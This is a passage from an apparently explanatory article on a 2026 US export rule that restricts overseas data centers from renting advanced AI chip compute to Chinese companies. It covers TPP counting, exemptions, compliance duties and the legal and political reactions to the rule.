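| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | Does not count |

The RTX 5090 counts because it is in 3A090.a. The control covers all 3A090 chips except memory chips, as well as computers and other products that contain the covered chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP includes only "the specified ICs or commodities." A gaming card outside 3A090, such as the RTX 5090 D, therefore appears to add nothing. A site with 700 H100s and 1,000 RTX 5090 Ds has a combined TPP of 15.8 million, but the rule counts only 11.1 million. An operator could fill a site with RTX 5090 Ds, rent all of them to a Chinese company and never reach the limit.

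The rule is stricter than before for the RTX 5090 because it allows no license exceptions and applies to data centers in any country. Read literally, it requires a full license for RTX 5090s bound for a large data center in China. Previously, exporters only had to give notice under NAC. But the rule applies only if the exporter knows about the data center, and many of these cards reach China through resellers.

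A customer with 757 H100s, just below the limit, could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second. That is the low end of the estimates for GPT-4's training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule is unclear on whether operators must add up the computing power they provide to separate restricted customers. If they don't have to, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s at the same site.

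BIS also announced a stricter reading of an older control, which since 2023 has required licenses for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS interprets this to include chips in a foreign data center if a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, according to Holland & Knight. A small site that works mainly for one Chinese customer could therefore need a license even if it is far below 12 million TPP.

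### Chips already installed

The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that keeps using chips it already has in China does none of these, so the rule barely affects the existing stock there. Reselling controlled chips inside China, or putting them to a restricted use, could legally count as a transfer, but American officials would struggle to detect it. National Law Review notes that chips in US data centers have not been exported, so the rule doesn't cover them either.

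Data centers in other countries face a stricter test. If an operator bought controlled chips lawfully and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a transfer and needs a license. Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have been granted a license, not just applied for one, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500 points out that the agency has not explained what it will consider, or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline.

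The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products, videos or posts for each user. This could help companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days.

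### Who pays for the data center rule

Most of the work falls on chip sellers and data center operators outside China. A seller must find out how an operator screens its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the operator doesn't provide this information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. The rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company, so operators may need to ask about their customers' customers.

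Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to rewrite contracts that don't entitle them to such information. Katten advises banks that lend to data centers to check tenants too, since a project could lose a large customer if BIS refuses a license. Earlier in November, before BIS published the rule, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

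The license requirement also burdens buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries it newly covers, unless they have headquarters or a parent in the United States. Suppliers to those American-owned buyers must instead send BIS monthly reports listing the buyers, products, TPP and quantities. A gaming shop in Singapore may therefore find it harder to import RTX 5090s than an American cloud company with a data center nearby.

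### Legal and political reactions

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has authority to regulate computing services. The agency advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

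The "for an entity" reading is the most disputed part. BIS maintains that the 2023 control always covered data centers used mainly by Chinese companies, and it has invited companies that broke it to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban existed for three years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past projects "contestable". If a court agreed with the critics, BIS could lose its strongest tool against smaller data centers, though Congress could restore it by passing the bill.

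The administration was divided. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it is part of the Commerce Department's regulations. A few days before its release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's shipments to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the House bill, had argued that controls on physical exports let China reach American technology "through the cloud". China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News.

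Enforcement will depend partly on the governments of the countries where the data centers are. Malaysia plans to look for smuggled GPUs by monitoring how much electricity data centers use. Monitoring would detect gaming cards as well as data center GPUs, whatever their export class. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that GPUs' actual power use varies and that the plan doesn't include physical audits.

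If the rule works, it could increase demand for consumer chips. Companies that lose access to rented H200s can still buy exempt gaming and workstation cards when they are available and run them in their own data centers.
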